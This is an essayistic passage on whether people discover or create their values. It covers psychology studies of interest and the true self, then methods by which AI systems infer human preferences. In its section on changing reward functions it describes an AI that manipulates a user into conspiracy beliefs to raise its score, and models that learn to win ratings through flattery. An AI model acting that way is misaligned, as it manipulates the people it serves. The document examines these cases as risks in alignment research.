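If the lawyer's answers about music and money conflict, what she does next may depend on whether she thinks there is a right answer to find. If she believes her passion already exists and has to be found, she might keep looking for years, or drop music as soon as practising becomes dull. Psychologists have studied the effects of such beliefs.

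Their results show how a belief affects people, not whether it is true. A climber who overrates his skill may climb better because of it, and an accurate opinion might make him freeze. Similarly, Schlegel and Hicks (2016) write in *Reflections on the Scientific Study of Meaning in Life* that no empirical research shows that people's sense that their lives are meaningful is any worse when it rests on things others might consider meaningless.

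### Fixed and growth theories of interest

*Implicit Theories of Interest* (O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton, 2018) reports five studies, with 470 participants in all, that compared two beliefs. People with a fixed theory of interest think their interests are already there and change little, while people with a growth theory think interests develop.

In the first two studies, a total of 267 students said how far they agreed with statements such as "your core interests will remain your core interests". They then read one article about technology and one about the arts or humanities. Students who agreed more strongly were less interested in the article outside their own field. Believing that interests are fixed may have narrowed their interests, but people who have only ever liked one kind of subject may also conclude that interests do not change.

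In the third study, the researchers therefore tried to induce the belief. Half the participants read an article claiming that interests stay much the same throughout life, and the other half read that interests change. People who had read about fixed interests were then less interested in material outside their field. This is better evidence that the belief has an effect. But since everyone read one of the two articles, the difference could mean that the first narrowed people's interests, the second widened them, or both.

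In the fourth study, students reported their beliefs about interests and, some weeks later, answered open-ended questions about what happens to people's motivation once they have discovered a passion. Those with a fixed theory were more likely to expect limitless motivation and few obstacles.

In the fifth study, participants again read that interests are fixed or that they develop, then watched an engaging video about Stephen Hawking's theories of black holes. Those who found the subject fascinating then read a much harder article about it. Interest fell in both groups, but more among those who had read that interests are fixed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do You Discover Your Passion, or Cultivate It?*, the gap was widest among people who found the article hard to understand. The researchers suggest that these people took the difficulty as a sign that black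 holes were not their interest after all.

They may have been right about that. Some may have learned that they liked films about physics but not physics itself. The experiment shows that a belief about interests can affect how people respond to difficulty, but it does not show which of them judged their own interests correctly. The interest it tested was also only minutes old, whereas the lawyer has played the cello since childhood.

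### Trials with students

O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton, with E. J. Horberg, then tested whether teaching the growth theory would help students in real courses. About 750 first-year students in Singapore took part, most of them drawn to the arts, humanities or social sciences. Progress Focused's *Growth mindset intervention increases interest in math and science* (2023) reports 175 in a pilot study and 580 in the main trial. Just before starting university, some students spent 30 minutes online reading and writing about how interests develop, even through difficulty and tedium. A control group learned study skills instead. Both groups had to take two courses in mathematics and science that year.

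The University of Exeter's *Liberal arts students taught to adopt ‘growth mindset of interest’ perform better* reports that, across the whole sample, students who had learned the growth theory were more interested in these courses by the end of the year and earned higher grades. The gains were greatest among students who had said beforehand that they were not a "maths or science person". Yale-NUS College's *A growth-mindset intervention boosts interest in math and science* (2023) reports greater interest and better grades only for this subgroup. Neither university says how large the gains were. Students who already liked mathematics had less interest to gain, so much of the average gain may have come from those who did not.

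Yale-NUS College adds that students earned higher grades because they had become more interested. This is harder to establish because the researchers could randomly assign who learned the growth theory, but not who became interested. Students may also become more interested in a subject because they are doing well in it.

A second trial, published in 2025, tested the reverse case with 151 students at a Singapore school known for mathematics and science, which had begun to give the arts equal weight. Nearly all the students identified with science and not with the arts. The University of Exeter's *Science students develop interest in arts following brief intervention* reports that, before their course began, one group read about research on interests and about older students who had developed new ones, then wrote about a time they had come to like something unexpectedly. A control group again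 learned study skills.

Seven months later, the students who had learned the growth theory identified more strongly with the arts than the control group did, and they identified with science as much as before. They also felt that they belonged at the school and suited its curriculum better. Jönköping University's *MMTC Researcher Co-Authors Study on Mindset Intervention to Support Multidisciplinary Education* (2025) reports that controls whose identification with the arts had grown tended to feel that they belonged less, a pattern absent among students who had learned the growth theory. Perhaps a science student who starts to love literature feels less out of place if she expects people's interests to grow. But the researchers did not choose whose interest in the arts would grow, so these controls may have differed from their classmates in other ways.

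In this trial, learning the growth theory affected grades indirectly, by increasing students' sense of belonging, which in turn predicted higher grades. This doesn't show that the group as a whole earned better grades. *A Growth Mind-Set Intervention Improves Interest but Not Academic Performance* reports another trial, of four online sessions teaching a growth mindset, with 491 computer science students. The sessions improved students' interest and had an indirect effect on grades, through how much students valued the subject, but had no significant overall effect on grades.

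Identifying with the arts is closer to valuing them than being curious about an article is. But the students reported this themselves, after a half-hour module that encouraged them to believe such changes happen, and some may have said what the module had led them to expect. The higher grades in mathematics and science are harder to explain this way.

### Finding a fit or developing a passion

People who believe that passions are found still seem to develop passion for their work. *Fanning the Flames of Passion* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes two beliefs about how people become passionate about their work. The "fit" belief is that passion comes from finding the right career, and the "develop" belief is that it grows over time. Earlier research, mostly with working adults, found that people with the fit belief put enjoyment first, while people with the develop belief gave more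 weight to things like pay because they expected to grow fond of a job they did not enjoy. Both beliefs predicted how much passion, satisfaction and commitment people reported, and Chen and colleagues conclude that people can become passionate about their work either way.

If the lawyer is looking for a fit, she might leave a firm she does not love for an orchestra she does. If she expects passion to develop, she might stay and look for cases she could care about. The second strategy has an obvious advantage when she cannot leave. In a survey of 309 third- and fourth-year university students, Chen and colleagues found that those who believed more strongly in developing a passion described using more ways to cultivate it, such as gaining practical experience or seeking out inspiring teachers. Students who did more of this also reported that their passion for their subject had grown more. But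 they were judging that growth from memory, and people who have come to love a subject may underestimate how much they liked it before.

Psychologists' measures of these beliefs also have problems. *Can You Develop New Interests?* (2021) reports that people interpret "change" differently in the 2018 questionnaire. Some take it to mean replacing an old interest with an unrelated one. Others think of an oil painter who learns watercolour, or of someone who will always be an artist but could also come to love mathematics. Someone with this last meaning in mind might agree that core interests never change, and so appear to hold a fixed theory, despite being quite open to new interests.

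When 188 people recruited online answered the original four statements, their answers were not very consistent with one another. They scored 0.47 on the usual measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 in the 2018 research. The answers also fit two separate beliefs better than opposite ends of one scale, as did the original data. People can apparently believe both that their interests resist change and that effort can change them. These problems mainly affect the studies that measured people's beliefs. They affect the third and fifth studies less, because those randomly assigned people to read different articles, although it remains unclear which belief the articles changed.

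The research on interests grew out of Dweck's theory of beliefs about ability, which has had mixed results. Case Western Reserve University's *How Firm Are the Foundations of Mind-Set Theory?* reports that Burgoyne and colleagues tested six of that theory's main claims with 438 people and found only small associations and no support for most of the claims. Lumen Learning's *Mindsets* describes two reviews from 2023 that disagree about whether teaching a growth mindset helps students. One found an average effect of only 0.05 standard deviations and raised concerns about the quality of the studies. The other found meaningful effects for some groups, such as students at risk of failing.

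These results do not refute the findings on interests, because believing you can become cleverer is different from believing you can come to like chemistry. But they are a reason to want independent replications, which the 2018 experiments seem to lack. O'Keefe worked on those experiments, both Singapore trials, and the research with Chen.

### Finding or making a true self

Another group of psychologists studied beliefs about the "true self", the person someone believes they are underneath. In *To Discover or to Create*, Schlegel, Vess and Arndt (2012) asked 311 students to rate, on a six-point scale, how much they agreed that people discover their true selves and that people must create them. The students agreed more with discovery (4.81 on average) than with creation (3.62). Those who agreed with one statement were slightly more likely to agree with the other, so the students did not treat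 the two as opposites.

The researchers then asked 75 other students and 173 university employees the same questions, and also how meaningful they found their lives. The table shows the correlations between people's answers.

| Belief about the true self | Correlation with meaning in life, students | Correlation with meaning in life, employees |
|---|---|---|
| People discover it | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| People create it | −0.04 | 0.17 |

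Schlegel and colleagues conclude that thinking in terms of discovery helps people find meaning, while thinking in terms of creation makes no difference at best. The students' answers fit this conclusion well, but the employees' fit it less well because the two beliefs were almost equally good predictors for them. The gap was somewhat wider once the researchers accounted for people's mood, age and how much they liked their true selves.

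They also measured how well people felt they knew their true selves, by asking how easy it was to list eight words describing who they really were. Among people who believed strongly in discovery, those who found this easier also found their lives more meaningful. Employees who believed in it only weakly showed no such link, and students who believed in it only weakly tended to find their lives less meaningful the easier they found the task. This makes sense, since knowing your true self is more likely to reassure you if you think it was there all along.

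None of this shows that believing in discovery makes life meaningful. The researchers tried to test that by having people write about how they had either discovered or created their true selves. Students who wrote about discovery reported more meaning in life afterwards, but employees did not.

People who are content with their lives may be more willing to say that they found themselves. Bench (2016) proposes that the more people approve of a change in someone, the more likely they are to see it as self-discovery. ISSEP's *The Role of the True Self in the Search for Meaning* reports that people who believe they have changed for the better think they are becoming their true selves, while those who believe they have changed for the worse think they are moving away from their true selves. If so, the feeling of having discovered a value is weaker evidence for a detection view than it seems. The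 lawyer might say that she had found out who she was after two happy years as a musician, but that she had lost herself if those years were miserable. She might say this even if the same process of practice and habit had changed her feelings about music in both cases.

### Useful beliefs and true ones

Stanford University's *Instead of ‘finding your passion,’ try developing it, Stanford scholars say* reports that O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton advise people to develop a passion instead of trying to find one. This advice doesn't show that people create their values, because the fixed theory claims much more than a detection view does. A detection view allows that values can change, that a person can have several, and that pursuing them can be hard. Frankfurt, for example, thinks that people discover what they love but also try to revive their desire for it when it fades. If the worth of music lies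 in the music, as McDowell would say, a listener may still need years of training to hear it.

The growth theory is not a creation view either. The students in Singapore learned that interest can come with time and effort, not that they could make mathematics matter by choosing it. A realist could describe this as learning to see what is good about mathematics. One student quoted by Chen and colleagues said that the more they learned about a subject, "the more I realized how much I enjoyed it". The researchers counted this as a way of cultivating passion, but the student described it as finding something out.

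O'Keefe's own story is also hard to classify, because his interest in mathematics was new but grew out of an interest he already had. He told the University of Exeter that he never liked mathematics as a child, but that it began to fascinate him in graduate school, when he realised it could help him answer questions about psychology.

The effects of these beliefs could not settle the dispute, because they are mixed. Believing that interests are fixed seems to make people give up sooner, while believing in a true self to be discovered goes with finding life more meaningful. Schlegel and colleagues notice this tension. A person might do best to believe that her interests develop and that her true self is discovered, but that would show only which beliefs are good for her.

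In one respect, the effects of these beliefs are evidence about whether they are true. If the trials are right, people who believe that their interests can develop are more likely to develop new ones, so the belief helps to make itself true. The opposite belief can do the same, since a student who is sure that she is not a maths person may avoid mathematics and then take her continuing lack of interest as proof. The trials therefore count against the claim that interests cannot change, though people may still keep the same broad priorities for years while taking up new subjects. The trials cannot show whether the students' new interest drew on something already in them, was a response to the subject's worth, or came from the effort itself.

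The result about black holes is probably the most useful one for the lawyer. If she joins an orchestra and finds the second month tedious, a fixed theory of interest might lead her to conclude that she never really loved music. One bad month is poor evidence of that, even if her love of music was there to be discovered all along. Still dreading every rehearsal after two years would be much better evidence.

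## How an AI could infer values that already exist

Suppose the lawyer gives an AI assistant access to ten years of her calendar and messages. In minutes, it could find that she has repeatedly turned down client dinners to rehearse, a pattern she took years to notice. If she already values music, an AI might infer this from such evidence, perhaps before she does.

### Scoring outcomes from choices

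The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, uses someone's behaviour to infer what they are trying to achieve. It represents their goals as a reward function, which gives each outcome a score, and assumes a model of how their choices depend on those scores. A program then searches for the reward function that best explains the choices under that model.

Many researchers assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually but not always pick the option with the higher score. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. If a rehearsal scores one point more than a client dinner, the lawyer will choose the rehearsal with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 73% of the time. If it scores two points more, she will choose it about 88% of the time. An AI that saw her choose the rehearsal on 88 evenings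 out of 100 would therefore infer a gap of about two points.

This method assumes a detection view, because it can find the scores only if they already exist. But the program would report a gap of two points even if she had no settled view and decided anew each evening. It would also infer one set of scores from the choices Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers made between bets, and another from the prices they put on the same bets.

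The scores also don't show what she likes about rehearsals. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The choice fits both a preference for small classes and a preference for universities that come earlier in the alphabet, though most people would guess the first.

### Opposite values, same choices

Without further assumptions, behaviour does not even show whether the lawyer likes or hates music. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) uses the word "planner" for whatever connects a person's values to their behaviour, including their skill, biases and mistakes. An AI sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the values and the planner from it.

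Let V be a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the lawyer actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. At six on a Thursday, V gives 1 to leaving for rehearsal and 0 to staying at her desk. At least three explanations then fit her behaviour perfectly:

| What she values | How she chooses | What she does at six on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| V | She always picks the option with the highest score | Leaves for rehearsal |
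| The opposite of V | She always errs and picks the option with the lowest score | Leaves for rehearsal |
| Nothing | She just acts this way, whatever the scores | Leaves for rehearsal |

The explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer would not help the AI choose between them. Any reward function fits her behaviour if the AI pairs it with a suitable planner. An AI acting on her behalf could therefore do great harm. Whatever it did, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

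When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing "values V and chooses well" into "values the opposite and chooses badly" takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. The true explanation is probably longer than any in the table, because it must include details such as how far she overestimates her energy on a weekday evening. An AI that prefers the simplest explanation could therefore choose a false one.

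The claim that the true explanation is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal evidence, such as how much people disagree about what is rational. It also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation was very short. But the point about the minus signs holds in any ordinary language, and it is enough to show that an AI cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

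An AI therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to value and what mistakes they tend to make. People rely on these all the time. The lawyer's colleagues would infer from her weekly rehearsals that she likes music, rather than that she hates it and keeps going by mistake.

The result does not refute detection views, since a person may have definite values that her behaviour does not reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but someone who could follow her reasoning would know which she wanted. To follow the reasoning in a human brain, they would first have to work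 out which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

Philosophical accounts of valuing can supply some of the missing assumptions. Street links valuing an end with seeing reasons to take the means to it, and Helm links it with a pattern of hopes and disappointments. Either account makes it hard to describe the woman in the second row as valuing the opposite of V. But an AI couldn't use either account to determine whether the lawyer stays at her firm because she values the law or because she is afraid to leave.

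### Learning how people err

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post on the 2018 result, compares these explanations with two physical theories that make identical predictions. An engineer could use either theory, but an AI trying to help the lawyer would act differently depending on which explanation it accepted. It would protect her Thursdays under one explanation and fill them with client dinners under another.

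Researchers have tried to describe human error more accurately. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites work in which modelling people's known irrationalities improved inference about what they wanted. But *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function, and cites research in which arbitrarily small errors in the model produced almost arbitrarily large errors in the result.

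Schwarzer and colleagues avoid having to model people's mistakes by training a program on examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it, so that it learns to recognise a goal even from clumsy attempts. This worked well on simulated robot tasks, where the researchers knew the goals. It is harder to apply to personal values because there is no group of people whose true values are known. If researchers used questionnaire answers instead, the program would learn to predict how people describe themselves, including where they are wrong about themselves.

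*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit on what an AI can learn by watching. Suppose 60% of the lawyer's rehearsals go well, but she mistakes a quarter of the bad ones for good ones. She will think 70% went well (60% + 0.25 × 40%). If she learns from experience as the paper's model assumes, her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased player whose rehearsals really go well 70% of the time.

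An AI can sometimes infer a person's values better by intervening than by only observing. A person with confirmation bias discounts bad results more heavily the more they already expect good ones. If the AI makes a user's favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on it and a biased one will probably persist. But the proof that this works concerns idealised users who only want good results. A real cellist who continues after ten bad rehearsals may be devoted to music, and Frankfurt would count her persistence as evidence that she cares about it.

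### What each detection view counts as evidence

If values lie in the person, an AI should consider much more than choices. The lawyer's messages might show that weeks without playing leave her low, or that she regretted missing a concert for a meeting. An AI could also look for the patterns of feeling that Helm describes by checking whether she was relieved when a rehearsal went ahead after all. It might know better than she does what she values, because it could compare hundreds of such occasions and she remembers a few. An AI that had read years of Marcel's letters might have doubted his conclusion that he no longer loved Albertine.

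An AI could misread this evidence just as a person could, and its records would cover some parts of someone's life more fully than others. The lawyer may write forty messages a day about work and none about practising alone, so an AI could easily overestimate how much the law matters to her.

If values lie in the world, an AI that knew everything about the lawyer would still have to judge whether a cellist's playing merited her admiration, and discount that admiration if he had been miming.

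The two views differ most over the man from the closed sect. An AI could tell from his records that he values the sect, but to judge whether it deserves his devotion, it would have to look at the sect itself. An AI making such judgements could commit the moralistic fallacy. For example, if its developers had trained it to give responsible advice, it might infer from the lawyer's duty to her children that music was worth less.

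### Values drawn from conversation

Language models can draw on assumptions about people that they pick up from human writing. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well a model can infer values this way, using 20 people in their twenties. Each chatted with a friendly chatbot called Day for about a month, sending 159 messages on average. Day's instructions did not mention values, so people talked about things like work, friends and dinner. They also completed a 57-item values questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, and a language model then tried to predict their answers from the chats.

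The model gave exactly the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 63.6% of the time. Random guesses would fall within one point between a third and a half of the time, so the chats helped, but not enormously. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. The study is from 2025, and newer models may do better.

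Yun and colleagues also had an AI answer five questions in each participant's voice, on subjects such as wealth and community. Participants rated four versions of each answer without knowing how the AI had produced them. The table shows their average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me").

| What the AI's answers reflected | Average rating |
|---|---|
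| The person's conversations | 77 |
| The person's questionnaire answers | 73 |
| Randomly chosen values | 51 |
| Views opposite to the person's | 35 |

Participants could evidently tell a good portrait from a bad one. But their ratings reflect style as well as values. For example, one participant said the AI had caught "the exact words" she used. The answers based on random values still reached the middle of the scale, partly because some were so agreeable and general that they could suit almost anyone.

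Finally, participants compared a chart of their questionnaire results with one based on the AI's predictions, again without labels. Fifteen preferred their own and five preferred the AI's. One of the five realised she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that being Korean had led her to pick too many answers in the middle of the scale. In cases like these, the AI's predictions may have been more accurate than the questionnaire results.

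It also made some poor inferences. It judged that one man cared little about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. One woman rated the importance of caring for nature 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it 2. She thought the AI's rating was fair because she did little to protect nature. Her feelings conflicted with her conduct, and the AI could not determine which mattered more just by collecting more of her messages.

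### What a user's agreement shows

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues note that they measured how well the portraits seemed to fit, which may differ from how well they did fit.

One participant's case shows why the difference matters. He had rated his country's security and stability 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it 2 and explained that he didn't really think about it. The subject had never come up in the chats. After reading the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but not mentioning national security to a friendly chatbot for a month is weak evidence that he doesn't care about it. The explanation may have persuaded him because it was fluent and written in the first person. People in the choice blindness experiments likewise defended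 answers they had never given.

Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct an AI's inferences. They had a language model list reasons for choosing between films, or between actions in moral dilemmas, and condense the reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth or privacy. Participants then made 20 choices. After each choice, some saw up to three inferences in plain words, for example that they liked highly emotional films. One group could affirm or remove each inference, while another could change its strength on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love".

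The ten named dimensions already predicted people's other choices better than ten random ones did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The next table shows what people's feedback added. In the last column, positive numbers mean people preferred the summary of their preferences that used their feedback over one that did not.

| Type of choice | Feedback | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the summary with feedback |
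|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Affirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Change the strength | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Affirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Change the strength | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Predictions became reliably more accurate in three of the four cases. They did not improve when people affirmed or removed inferences about films, but people clearly preferred the resulting summary. They may have liked it because it repeated what they had just approved.

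A user's agreement is therefore only weak evidence by itself that a portrait is true. Researchers could make it more informative by showing people their own portrait beside a stranger's, without labels. They could also check whether a portrait predicted what people did and felt some months later. If the AI told the lawyer that she valued music above the law, her misery when the quartet broke up would be stronger evidence than her agreement.

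### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Most of these methods infer preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preferences combine values with other signals. If the lawyer watches videos until two in the morning, her choices suggest that she prefers videos to sleep. But she may see no value in watching them, just as Watson's squash player wants to hit his opponent but sees no value in doing so. An app that showed her more videos would satisfy her preference but make it harder for her to live by her values.

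Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the term "preferentist" for approaches that treat human preferences as basic, whether in describing people or in deciding what an AI should do. They want AI researchers to model how people evaluate their options and weigh different values against each other. An AI that followed this approach would try to learn what the lawyer values in music and in the law, as well as which she picks.

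Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. They judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and that 53% treated values as static. The 53% figure is less reliable, because pairs of readers agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treated values as static, compared with 85.5% on whether it relied on preferences. The sample may also overstate how much the field relies on preferences, because Smart and colleagues chose papers that cited at least one of four influential works, and these include some of the best-known papers on training AI with human preferences.

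There is still a reasonable case for using preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann call inferring them from choices "an often acceptable approximation", though they warn that someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. Researchers can also test a model of preferences by checking whether it predicts new choices, which is harder to do with a description of someone's values. Such a description also may not be enough to decide what to do. An AI that knew how much the lawyer valued independence would still not know whether she should accept an orchestra's two-year contract.

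For many tasks, preferences are all an AI needs. If the lawyer always books an aisle seat, an AI assistant can book one without asking whether aisle seats matter to her. Her past choices are a much worse guide to whether she should leave the firm. She may have stayed for fifteen years because she loves the law, because she needed the salary or because she never seriously considered leaving. An AI that took those years to show a preference for the law would not distinguish between these reasons.

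## What an AI should do if asking and helping change the values

If the lawyer's fifteen years at a firm do not show whether she prefers the law, an AI could look for more evidence. On a detection view, it might eventually find the answer. On creation and partly-made views, more evidence may not help, because she may not have settled the question yet.

An AI that had read every letter Sartre's student wrote could have learned how much he had done for his mother. If Sartre was right, it still could not have found out whether he should stay with her, because that depended on a choice he had not yet made. Baker similarly thinks the lawyer's desires may have no definite order until her own verdict gives them one. If so, the most accurate thing an AI could tell her is that the evidence is balanced. It might forecast a 60% chance that she will choose music, but it would be forecasting a decision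 rather than measuring a value. It could still help her decide. For example, if Street's constructivism is right, it could point out that her injured wrist gives her a reason to miss a rehearsal.

Once she makes up her mind, her avowal may settle what she values, because it commits her to living accordingly. A confident prediction could stop her from making up her mind for herself. Suppose the assistant tells her on Monday that she values music more. If she believes the prediction, it may come true by the summer, as Baker's verdicts can. But she would have accepted it as Moran's patient accepted her therapist's account of her feelings, without working out what each life was worth. A friend's prediction could have the same effect, but a friend is less likely than the assistant to rearrange her calendar to fit it.

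What a person says she values should not override all other evidence. A man who says he believes in racial equality but feels solidarity only with his own race is wrong about himself, even if he is sincere, and an AI could fairly mention the conflict.

### Three choices in a row

Even a simple case raises the question of which preference an AI should serve. Suppose someone chooses between options A and B three times and picks A every time. Let *d* be how much more she values A than B. She picks A with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*), as in the noisily rational model. Before her first choice, an assistant considers it equally likely that *d* is +1 (she prefers A) and that *d* is −1 (she prefers B).

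If her values are fixed, *d* stays the same. The alternative is that each choice adds 0.5 to the value of the option she picked. Experiments suggest that choosing can have this kind of effect, though the 0.5 is invented.

| | Chance of picking A first | Second | Third | All three times | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values, preferred A | 73% | 73% | 73% | 39.1% | +1 |
| Fixed values, preferred B | 27% | 27% | 27% | 1.9% | −1 |
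| Changing values, preferred A | 73% | 82% | 88% | 52.6% | +2.5 |
| Changing values, preferred B | 27% | 38% | 50% | 5.1% | +0.5 |

With fixed values, the chance that she preferred A at the start is 39.1/(39.1 + 1.9), or about 95%. With changing values, it is 52.6/(52.6 + 5.1), or about 91%. The assistant's estimate of her original preference is similar in both cases, but with changing values she now prefers A by 0.5 even if she first preferred B.

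The assistant may also have caused part of the change. Suppose it picked A for her the first time, and going along with that pick added the same 0.5. The first pick is no evidence of what she preferred, so the chance that she started out preferring A drops to about 79%, though she still ends up preferring it.

If A and B are snacks, the assistant should probably serve the preference she has now, since she will enjoy A and loses little by giving up B. If A is another year at the firm and B is a year with an orchestra, the answer is less obvious. She may have learned that she likes the work, or she may have just got used to it, and the model represents both as the same half-point. The assistant could tell her how her choices have gone, including any it made for her, and ask what she thinks of the change.

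### Whose evaluation counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in general terms in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of an AI's decisions has possible situations, possible actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change which state the person is in.

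In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would at first score this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing more at +100. If the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, its total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and positive from the third. It will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

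Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets an AI could have:

| What the AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's evaluation at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to please, as with Bob |
| Their evaluation at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI gains even more from changing them |
| Their evaluation at the start | The AI holds them to views they would have outgrown |
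| The evaluations they would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help them improve on those, and may still influence them |
| Their evaluation at each moment, without altering how their preferences develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their evaluation of the next step only | The AI is less capable, and may still offer clickbait |
| One set of evaluations chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
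| Every version of the person, each of whom must like the result at least as much as if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing is often the only acceptable option |

Serving someone's original preferences is not a safe way to avoid manipulating them, as another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he would come to hate the life if he tried it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

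The last target in the table allows some helpful influence. Callard's music student wants to love music and would presumably be glad if she came to love it, so an AI could help her. The lawyer's case is harder because she may become someone who is glad of her choice whether she stays at the firm or leaves. Pushing her either way would then be worse than not pushing her, from the standpoint of the person she could become by making the other choice.

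Carroll and colleagues think some existing methods already reward influence. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time roughly follow the first target. Training a language model on people's ratings of its answers is closer to the second, because people rate the answers after reading them and the model can learn to get high ratings through flattery. These comparisons rely on simplifications. The examples with Bob and Derek prove that a target can fail, but they don't estimate how often it does.

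Mathematics cannot determine which target is right. If the AI gives Bob piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers could describe a boy who hates practising until he comes to love it, and many people would approve of that influence. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an AI cannot infer fixed values without assumptions about people. When values change, it also needs assumptions about which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people generally help each other acceptably without solving this problem.

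### Limits on changing someone

Kanwal and Tran think it is implausible that AI systems could avoid influencing people's preferences, so they propose rules for how they may do it. On their view even a question is an intervention, so their model separates what an AI does from how it presents information and options. The AI tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits:

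- It should not create serious or lasting conflict between the layers of the person's preferences, for example between the lawyer's wants this evening and her long-term commitments.
- At the end of the period, the person should not wish that things had gone differently.
- Its influence should be neither too large nor too fast. At each step, the AI's designers compare the person's expected preferences with those she would have under some baseline, such as no intervention. They cap the difference at each step and the sum of the differences over the whole period.
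- The factual beliefs behind the person's preferences should not become less accurate on average.
- The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

An AI that recruited people for a closed sect could pass the first two tests, since a thoroughly indoctrinated man might have no inner conflict and be grateful for the indoctrination. The second test has the same weakness as serving someone's final evaluation, because the AI may have shaped the person who gives it. The other three are more likely to rule out such recruiting. The five together seem better than Frankfurt's test of wholeheartedness, which the indoctrinated man would pass.

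But someone has to set the limits. A good music teacher changes a pupil a great deal compared with no teacher, but perhaps very little compared with another good teacher. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary. They suggest a human tutor as the comparison for an educational AI, and accept that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction. Designers must still decide how to measure a change in preferences and how much change to permit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these are normative choices and argue for making them explicit. That would let people criticise the choices but not determine who should make them, and a company that earns more when people talk to its assistant has a reason to set loose limits.

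Users could set their own limits, but the assistant would still have to decide which preference counts. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Delaying the new instruction until the next morning might help, because the assistant would not have to obey a passing craving or hold her to the old rule for ever.

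### Drawing values out in conversation

Some researchers use language models to help people work out what they want before an AI acts on it. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people to teach an AI what they meant by respectful behaviour. Participants watched a simulated agent picking apples among orchards that belonged to different agents, and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. A language model generated guesses about which features they were relying on and suggested others to consider. The method lets people revise their explanations until they say their view is stable, though the study allowed only one round. The model then prompted participants to discuss the example where its uncertainty was highest. Another nine people used the method for dilemmas about self-driving cars.

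Participants then judged 50 new scenarios. The AI predicted their judgements 9–12% more accurately than a version that collected explanations without the reflective dialogue. But participants made these judgements after the dialogue, so the improvement may be partly because the AI had suggested some of the features they went on to use. Researchers could test this by having people judge the same scenarios before and after the dialogue.

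*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the result of an interview more directly. The researchers asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed of social media posts. An AI then interviewed some of them, asking what the feed was for and raising details they might have missed, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in light humour. Others revised their descriptions alone, using similar instructions. The researchers built feeds of real posts from the descriptions. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description and 23% were neutral. People who had worked alone were almost evenly split.

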